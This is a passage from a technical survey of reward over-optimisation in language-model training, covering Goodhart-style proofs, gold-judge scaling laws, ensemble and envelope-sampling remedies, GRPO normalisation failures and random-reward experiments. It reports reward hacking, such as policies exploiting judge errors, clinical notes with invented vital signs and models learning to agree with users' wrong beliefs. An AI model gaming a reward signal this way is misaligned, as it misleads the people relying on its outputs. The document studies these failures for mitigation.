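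Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty doesn't rule this out. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that if the reward under the original policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is always some policy with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's average quality is almost the same as the original's.

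The proof raises the total probability of answers with rewards above some high value t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of these answers scores more than t. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that chance is one in a billion, and raising it to 1% adds about 15 points to the average reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, raising the chance to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards of the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

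The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case quality might still improve. They are more pessimistic about training programs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because once the average reward is large, the policy can trade some quality for more extreme errors without moving further from the original policy. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, prevents the catastrophic case but can distort the goal where very large gains and losses matter, as in financial trading.

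If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result, under slightly stronger conditions, for selecting only answers whose scores exceed a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers rises without limit when errors are light-tailed, but returns to the original average when they are heavy-tailed.

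The researchers measured two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a language model produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13 nats. Both reward models therefore appear light-tailed, although no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

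Even if the judge's errors have light tails, strong selection can fail to find the best answers when the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all extremely high scores go to answers in this middle range. Very strong selection therefore almost always picks answers that are no more than one standard deviation better than average.

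### Measured over-optimisation curves

Measuring how true quality changes under strong selection would take very many human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a *gold judge*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model while tracking the gold judge's score. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell.

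Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that the change in gold score closely followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 2.5 nats, for example, it would fall between the second and third rounds of best-of-4. After five rounds, about 71% of the peak gain would be left.

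Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

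With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly, and both a and b changed smoothly with size. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's. A KL penalty made training converge earlier without improving the gold score reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

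They attribute the term containing *a* partly to ordinary selection of errors, as in the normal case, and they attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that quality falls despite light tails because answers with the largest errors also tend to have features that lower true quality.

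Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with public models and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Because human raters typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the gold labels reversed. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest score as the reward. This removed over-optimisation in best-of-N selection up to N = 12,500. The five models shared the same training data, so many of the largest errors must have come from chance differences between them. Averaging the scores was not enough when the labels were noisy, because one very inflated score can still raise the average. With reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score removed over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

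### How much selection the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the benefit of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a reassessment published in September 2026. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of D can raise average quality by at most

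σ · √( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit on the right arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about which of the other answers are good, and the best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln n) above the average.

Beyond a divergence of about ln(pM), further optimisation can improve quality only a little and risks over-optimisation. Each additional round of best-of-4 eventually adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the divergence, so by this rule each round needs roughly four times as many comparisons as the one before. The quality gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling it from 600 would take about 130 billion.

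To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge from the Llama family and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest size, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten reward models trained on different amounts of data, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because ln M fitted almost as well, the results for this size can't establish that the law involves a square root. The evidence was stronger for the two larger sizes, where √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M in the tests without label noise.

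The law also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an exponential tilt, and it again explained 99.1% of the variation for the smallest size. They computed the tilt by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, so this result doesn't show how gradient training would behave. When they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, the fits were somewhat looser but the pattern remained. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

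### What a gold judge can show

With a gold judge, researchers can score millions of answers consistently and see exactly where a small reward model departs from the source of its training labels, so it suits comparisons of optimisation methods, dataset sizes and reward models. But the values of a and b, and the divergence at which quality peaks, may not be the same for human raters.

Gao and colleagues treat the gold judge's scores as true quality, but the gold judge also makes errors. If it overrates confident answers, the reward models trained on its labels probably will too, and a policy that becomes overconfident will seem to improve. The researchers acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want, and that errors shared between reward models could make the results unrepresentative. Strong selection also produces answers unlike those the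 gold judge was trained on, so its scores may be least reliable where the researchers look for a decline. A falling gold score is good evidence that the two judges disagree, but a rising one is weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers.

### Choosing which answers to label

Developers can correct a judge with a small number of expert labels, but if a loophole appears in one answer in a thousand, labeling 100 random answers will miss it about 90% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) proposes *envelope sampling*, which concentrates the labels on answers that training might make common.

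The developers first train the original model against the uncorrected judge. They sample answers from the resulting model, keeping rarer answers with higher probability. Experts label the kept answers, and the developers use those labels to correct the judge. They then return to the original model and train it against the corrected judge.

To decide how strongly to favour rare answers, the method considers every reward function within a chosen distance of the judge. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that an exact tilt with any of those reward functions could give it. These maximum probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, form the envelope. If an answer has probability q under the judge-optimised model, its value before rescaling is

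q / ( q + (1 − q) · exp(−s(q)/β) ), with s(q) = min{ v/√(q(1−q)), S }.

Here v is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the correction to the judge under the judge-optimised model, and S bounds how much the correction can differ between two answers. Suppose there are only two answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and s/β = 2 for both. The envelope then raises the rarer answer's share to 31%.

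The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far the final model falls short of one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty from each model's reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ C · V / (2β),

where V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution from which the labelled answers come. C is the largest factor by which any of the possible trained models could make an answer more common than it is in that distribution. The envelope gives the smallest possible worst-case C. However, the guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within the chosen distance of the original judge, which developers usually can't verify. It also assumes that training produces an exact tilt.

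The first experiment used Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness, so it favoured notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. For each sampling method, another language model rewrote the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes.

| | Untrained model | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels on envelope samples |
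|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the reference judge (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The trained models' results are averages over three random seeds. Envelope sampling prevented most of the harm, but quality was hardly better than before training. The reference judge was also a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a closely related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the instructions. Some of the measured advantage could therefore reflect preferences the two models share, and physicians might rate the notes differently.

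In the second experiment, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user believed. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tilting, and an exact tilt towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the tilted model's error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after the same number on envelope samples. Labelling every answer to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. Because each question had only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the tilt exactly, so the experiment tests the choice of which answers to label without the complications of real training.

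## How score normalisation turns tiny or random differences into full-size updates

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a lead of a thousandth of a point can count as much as a lead of a whole point. Random scores also produce full-size updates.

### A group whose scores barely differ

In practice, the formula for the advantage has a small constant c in the denominator:

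A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + c).

Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701. The mean is 0.700 and the standard deviation about 0.0007, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 would give the same advantages, although the gaps between them are a thousand times larger.

The constant c prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal, and it is usually too small to do anything else. With c = 10⁻⁶, the best answer in the example still gets an advantage of 1.41. A constant of 0.01 would reduce that to 0.09, but would shrink advantages by only 2% in a group where half the answers pass and half fail. The right value depends on the scale of the judge's scores.

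For a habit that the judge slightly favours, the size of the preference can drop out altogether. If a share p of the answers in a group show the habit, score δ points more than the others and are otherwise equal to them, the standard deviation is δ·√(p(1 − p)). The gap in advantage between the two kinds of answer is then

δ / ( δ·√(p(1 − p)) ) = 1 / √(p(1 − p)).

With two such answers in a group of eight, the gap is 2.31 whether δ is 0.01 or 1. If the scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a δ of 0.01 gives a gap of 0.03. A δ of 0.01 therefore has about 70 times as much effect on prompts where the answers are otherwise equal. When a judge combines a pass-or-fail test with a small style bonus, these prompts include all those the policy always or never solves.

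Dividing the reward by the standard deviation has the same effect on the exponential tilt as multiplying β by the standard deviation. For the group with scores around 0.700, this makes the KL penalty about 1,400 times weaker relative to the reward.

### Dark and oversaturated pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) named this effect the *illusory advantage* in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a public image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per prompt. When the reward model UnifiedReward scored the pictures, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Training with another reward model, HPSv2, led to oversaturated colours. Pictures for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly the same score, so a reward model's slight preference for darkness or strong colour can determine much of the update.

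The paper's remedy is to replace scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of pictures in a group of G, and the reward for picture i is

w_i = (number of pictures that picture i beats) / (G − 1).

GRPO then normalises these win rates in the usual way. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. The original model scored 61.3. Training with HPSv2 lowered this to 58.8, while UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6 and win rates raised it to 69.5. Adding a second reward model to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it.

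Win rates do not make the updates smaller. If the judge ranks eight pictures consistently, the best gets an advantage of about +1.53 and the worst about −1.53, however similar the pictures are. A judge that always picked the darker of two equally good pictures would still push the policy towards darker pictures at full strength. The benefit of win rates depends on the judge being more reliable when it compares two pictures than when it scores each one separately, as the paper argues it is. In the main comparison, the win rates came from UnifiedReward-Think and the scores came from a different model, so some of the six-point difference may come from using a better judge.

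Three other image-quality models, not used in training, all rated the HPSv2-trained model slightly above the original, despite its oversaturated colours.

### Agents that learn to be predictable

In language-model training, the same division can make a harmless-looking bonus destroy a policy. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned none. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a reward at every step for predicting the next observation:

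prediction reward at step t = λ · (accuracy at step t − accuracy at step t − 1), with λ = 0.1.

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to λ times the change in accuracy from first to last. That total is at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

The trouble starts in groups where every attempt fails. If s_i is the part of an attempt's reward that comes from prediction, before multiplication by λ, then its advantage is

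A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s + c),

which is almost exactly (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s). The coefficient λ cancels, so a smaller bonus gives the same update. This holds as long as the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation in the group. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size in such groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. They could get that large because the training program normalised across all the individual steps in a group, up to 200 of them, instead of across the four attempts.

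An agent can predict its observations most easily if it stays where nothing changes. As the policy moved towards such behaviour, it failed more often, which produced more groups in which only prediction mattered. The four-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34% at training step 25 and fell to zero by step 85. The model ended up predicting every observation correctly while using all 50 steps allowed per task. The title refers to the old puzzle of why people don't retreat to a dark, empty room if, as some theories hold, minds try to minimise surprise.

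The table gives final success rates for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| With prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, λ reduced to 0.01 | at most 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, groups of failures dropped | 39.6% |
| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
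| With a random reward of matching variance | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward then brought no benefit. The random reward did serious damage but did not drive success to zero. The agent could not earn more of it by behaving differently, so it had no degenerate strategy to settle on.

Nothing Wang tried restored a policy once it had collapsed, including running 120 more steps, gradually reducing λ to zero, and switching late to the formula without the division. Reducing λ to zero before success began to decline did prevent collapse. Many of these figures come from single runs and are uncertain by several points. That uncertainty matters when comparing 49.5% with 51.6%, but not for the collapse, which occurred in all eleven runs that kept this reward and the division throughout and had no other safeguards.

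### Shaped rewards and group filters

Many training programs discard groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, because pass-or-fail rewards give no advantage there. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, then samples further prompts to refill the batch. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, shows what can happen when the filter looks at the wrong number. The experiments used a *shaped reward*, meaning a task reward with an extra term to guide learning:

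reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ · min(length/512, 1),

where length is in characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest one now scores best. A filter that checks whether the shaped rewards are all equal will keep a group of eight failures of different lengths, whereas one that checks correctness will drop it. Yu calls the resulting advantages *phantom advantages*, because they reflect no difference in correctness.

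Yu trained Qwen2.5 models for 40 steps with λ = 0.3 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and the harder MATH problems. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 71.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved a little over half of the MATH problems. The table shows the share of problems solved after training, with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

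| Groups used for training | GSM8K, with division | GSM8K, without | MATH, with division | MATH, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Those with unequal shaped rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Those with both correct and wrong answers | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The GSM8K results with division are averages over four runs, and all the others are single runs. In the collapsed runs, answers shrank to between 1 and 18 tokens. Reducing λ to 0.1 did not prevent this on GSM8K, which is consistent with the coefficient cancelling.

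Yu repeated the test with an existing DAPO training program, changing only the filter setting, to check that the effect didn't depend on the experimental filter. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% with filtering by shaped reward and rose from 71.4% to 76.3% with filtering by correctness. The program gave no error or warning in either case. DAPO's published settings already filter by correctness, so the risk comes from changing that setting when the reward has an extra term.

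The damage depends on which behaviour the extra term favours. When Yu reversed the length term so that longer wrong answers scored higher, accuracy stayed above 73% with every filter. A bonus for correctly formatted wrong answers also caused no collapse. A model that pads its answers can still work through the problem, which it cannot do in one or two tokens. The damage also depends on the model's starting ability. The larger Qwen model already solved 91% of GSM8K problems, and at most one group in 32 consisted entirely of failures, so the length term was rarely the only source of score differences within a group.

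### The cost of removing the division

The variant without the division is *Dr. GRPO*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to correct other biases in GRPO, including one towards long wrong answers. The advantage is simply

A_i = r_i − group mean.

Yu's example is a group of failures with shaped rewards between −0.30 and −0.05. With the division, the advantages reach about ±1.4, as large as in an informative group. Without it, they reach only about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a group with both correct and wrong answers.

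But the division also helps the policy learn from rare successes. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Dr. GRPO may therefore take longer on hard problems, although neither Wang nor Yu observed a clear loss in their short runs.

Dr. GRPO also makes training sensitive to the units of the reward. Doubling every score doubles the advantages, and a judge that uses a wide range of scores will outweigh one that uses a narrow range. It doesn't remove a judge's bias either. The score of 0.701 in the first example still gets a positive advantage, although it is 0.001 instead of 1.41, so a steady preference still accumulates at a rate proportional to its size.

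Even without the division, one badly wrong score changes the group mean and therefore every other answer's advantage. Suppose seven answers score 0 and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth a positive score. Ordinary GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, whatever the size of the mistake. Dropping the eighth answer after normalisation still leaves the other seven penalised. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each answer in two ways and reduces its weight before normalisation if one score is suspiciously higher than the other. It also shrinks the whole group's update when most of its scores look unreliable. On medical questions, this method raised an independent judge's score from 0.27 to 0.32, but it can't detect an error that affects both scores equally.

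### Drift under a judge that carries no information

Suppose the judge ignores the answers and gives each one a reward of 1 or 0 by tossing a coin. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that each answer's advantage is then equally likely to be positive or negative and averages zero. This is the J = 0 case of the law of motion, in which the judge gives learning no direction.

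The individual updates are still large. In a group of eight, the average size of an advantage is 0.93, the same as with a perfect judge when half the answers are correct. The policy therefore takes steps of ordinary size in random directions and can drift far from its starting point by chance.

Repeated filtering gives the simplest example. In each round, a program keeps n answers at random, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. A habit's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but its actual share moves up or down by chance. Every run eventually reaches either 0%, where the habit is gone, or 100%, where no alternative is left. Because the average over many runs never changes, a habit that starts at 1% takes over in 1% of runs and disappears from the rest. If a model starts with a hundred equally common ways of opening an answer, one of them will eventually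 replace all the others, even though the selection is random.

Population geneticists call the equivalent process in living things *genetic drift*. It is slow when n is large, because the chance that two random answers differ shrinks by only 1/n of its value each round. It halves about every 69 rounds with 100 kept answers and every 693 rounds with 1,000. By comparison, a steady tilt of 0.1 takes a habit from 1% to half of all answers in 46 rounds.

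Gradient training does not bring the share of answers with a habit to exactly 0% or 100%, but the share can stay near either value for a long time. If a single parameter controls the habit, a typical random step changes the share about 127 times less at 1% than at 50%, because at 1% a group rarely contains answers both with and without the habit.

Pure drift has no preferred direction, so it should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others. If random rewards raise accuracy consistently, something other than the judge must be giving the updates a direction.

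### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported such gains in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several kinds of reward, then measured its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points from a starting point of 49.4%. Random rewards, which gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1, raised it by 21.4 points. Rewarding answers for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the presence of a final answer in a box raised it by 13.8.

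Reward probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70% gave similar improvements, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because all advantages were then zero.

The results were much weaker on the eight other models Shao and colleagues trained, which included versions of Meta's Llama 3 and of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Wrong-answer rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random and wrong-answer rewards left most Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains mostly disappeared on questions written after its training data ended, which came from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Rewards for anything other than correct answers changed accuracy on those questions by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

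Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, started from baselines that were too low. Graphcore Research's short review of that paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, puts the untrained model's score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Against that baseline, the gain would be about 6.5 points from random rewards and about 14 from correct ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the higher baselines used example solutions in the prompt. But Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model's starting score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could raise it. Some of the improvement may therefore be ability that the model already had but the test prompt had hidden.

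### What could give random updates a direction

One candidate explanation is *clipping*, the rule that stops GRPO from changing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. With that limit, random updates can lower a 90% probability only to about 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. For such a token, the rule can block only downward updates, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

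Clipping would strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones, so it doesn't explain on its own why accuracy rises. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it did in about 65% of its answers before this training, even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code, and accuracy rose with that share.

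As a rough estimate, if the two accuracies stayed fixed, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would increase overall accuracy by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even a policy that always used code would reach only 60.9%. The switch to code can therefore account for at most about half of the 21.4 points, unless training also made one or both kinds of answer more accurate.

Memorised test questions could account for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 54.6% of them correctly, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards gave steady improvement. According to the paper, clipping plays a part in this too, because it strengthens the likely tokens of a memorised answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*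 (2026) found gains from wrong rewards in the newer Qwen3-8B as well, but not in Llama or OLMo. Those two models also got no better at completing partial test questions. However, the sign of memorisation was weaker in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Chen and colleagues dispute both clipping and contamination as general explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. Clipping does make the policy's answers less varied, but they find that lower variety alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model. They propose instead that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This would explain why strong models are more likely to improve, but it is less clear why they should improve on average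 when the expected advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the training method and evaluation.

A more recent paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compares how two saved versions of OLMo 2 respond to training on the same randomly rewarded answers. One version was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective and task-focused data. Mao, Yu and colleagues used each version to generate answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. They did 16 runs for each combination of answer source and trained version.

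| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average change in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the difference can't come from how many wrong answers happened to receive a reward. Memorised test questions probably don't explain it either, because the problems were newly generated. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had the relevant skills but did not use them reliably, so even random updates could sometimes bring them out.

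The prompt also affected the result. In another test, the researchers replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and trained an even later version of the model, which started at 20.5% accuracy. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction probably made the model produce its usual style of mathematical reasoning, which the updates could then strengthen.

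The best runs should be interpreted with some caution. Drift alone would produce a few very good runs among many unremarkable ones, and choosing the best by test score uses the information about correct answers that the random rewards left out. The average changes are better evidence that random updates favour existing skills, but they are much smaller. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

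## When the judge changes along with the model

So far the judge has stayed the same while the policy changed, but in practice the judge often changes too. If a language model grades its own answers, every update to the model also changes the judge. Developers can also retrain a separate reward model between rounds, using new outside labels for the policy's latest answers. Self-grading can make a preference grow faster, while new outside labels can stop the growth, though not always.

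### Feedback from the policy to the judge

A small change to the earlier arithmetic shows the difference. Let h_t be the amount by which t rounds have raised a habit's log-odds. With an unchanging judge and a moving reference, every round adds the same tilt a. Now suppose the tilt also depends on how far the habit has already spread:

h_{t+1} = h_t + a + b·h_t.

The number b describes how the judge's preference responds to the policy. If b is positive, the judge favours the habit more strongly as the habit spreads, and

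h_t = a · ((1 + b)^t − 1) / b,

which grows exponentially. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, a habit goes from 1% to half of all answers in about 18 rounds, compared with 46 when b is zero. If b is slightly negative, the judge's preference weakens as the habit spreads, and h levels off at a/|b|. With b = −0.05, the habit never exceeds 6.9% of answers.

A positive b also amplifies noise. In the earlier example, where the judge didn't change and the noise was 0.5 per round, the probability that the accumulated tilt was still against the favoured habit fell to 2% after 100 rounds. With b = 0.1, it never falls below 18%, because a random shift in an early round grows at the same rate as the bias. Repeated runs of a self-grading model can therefore end up with quite different habits, even if the starting model slightly favours one of them.

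### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan and colleagues introduced this kind of training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). *CREAM*, by Wang and colleagues, describes it as iterative DPO in which the model also scores its own answers, following a grading instruction, so nobody has to label preferences by hand. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to let the judge change, which is that a frozen judge can hold back a policy that keeps improving.

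Models with about 7 billion parameters are poor graders when they follow a written instruction, and Wang and colleagues found that training on such grades made their models worse from the first round. They therefore used a score that needs no instruction:

r(y) = ln π_t(y) − ln π_0(y),

where π_t is the current policy and π_0 the original one. An answer's score is the amount by which training has already raised its log-probability.

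If a program used this score as the reward for an exact tilt with β = 1 and the latest policy as the reference, h would double in every round, which is the case a = 0 and b = 1. If a rare habit's log-odds then rose by 0.1 by chance, the habit would grow from 1% to more than half of all answers in six more rounds. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so the growth may be slower. But the winner is always the answer whose probability has risen more (or fallen less) since the start, so each round of labels reinforces the changes that earlier rounds made.

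Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training in this way converges, because neither step can increase the training loss. This is weak reassurance, since a low loss only means that the model fits labels it produced itself.

### Forced choices between near-equal answers

Self-rewarding training gave these smaller models little or no benefit after several rounds. Wang and colleagues suspect that bias accumulated. They attribute it to making the model choose between answers that are about equally good, since DPO treats the resulting labels as certain.

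Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points to the longer of two answers, and the difference in quality between the answers is normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the standard deviation of that difference is 1 point, the longer answer wins 54% of the time. If the answers are closer in quality and the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the longer one wins 84% of the time, so the same preference determines many more of the labels.

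CREAM relies less on the labels when two successive versions of the model disagree. In each round, the policy writes five answers to a prompt. CREAM ranks them by the current version's scores and again by the previous version's. It then computes *Kendall's tau* by taking the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing the result by the total number of pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The *consistency rate* C is the average of (tau + 1)/2 over all prompts, so it would be 0.8 if tau were 0.6 for every prompt.

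The program then takes the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt as winner and loser, and minimises

C · L(winner, loser) + (1 − C) · L(loser, winner),

where L is the DPO loss and the second term swaps the labels. If m is the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula, this loss is smallest at

m = ln( C / (1 − C) ).

The target is 1.39 when C = 0.8. When C = 0.5, it is zero, so the model learns no preference between the two answers. With ordinary labels, C is 1 and the target is infinite, so training keeps strengthening the model's preference for one answer for as long as it runs, even if the two are equally good.

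Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of preference training. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks of science questions, common sense and school mathematics. Before the preference rounds, this average was 80.2% for Llama 3 and 49.4% for Llama 2.

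| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Self-rewarding with an added penalty for departing from the reference | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model, aided by correct answers | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

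Ordinary self-rewarding lowered the score of the weaker model, Llama 2, by about nine points in two rounds. CREAM prevented the loss, but Llama 2 still scored far below the result with an outside judge.

It is less clear that a growing bias caused the decline. Under ordinary self-rewarding, the consistency rate between successive versions of the model was 0.39 after the first round and 0.46 after the second, so they ordered more than half of the pairs differently. A single preference that grew steadily would make them agree. The low rates suggest unstable judging, although another measure from the same comparison, a rank correlation, was positive at 0.36.

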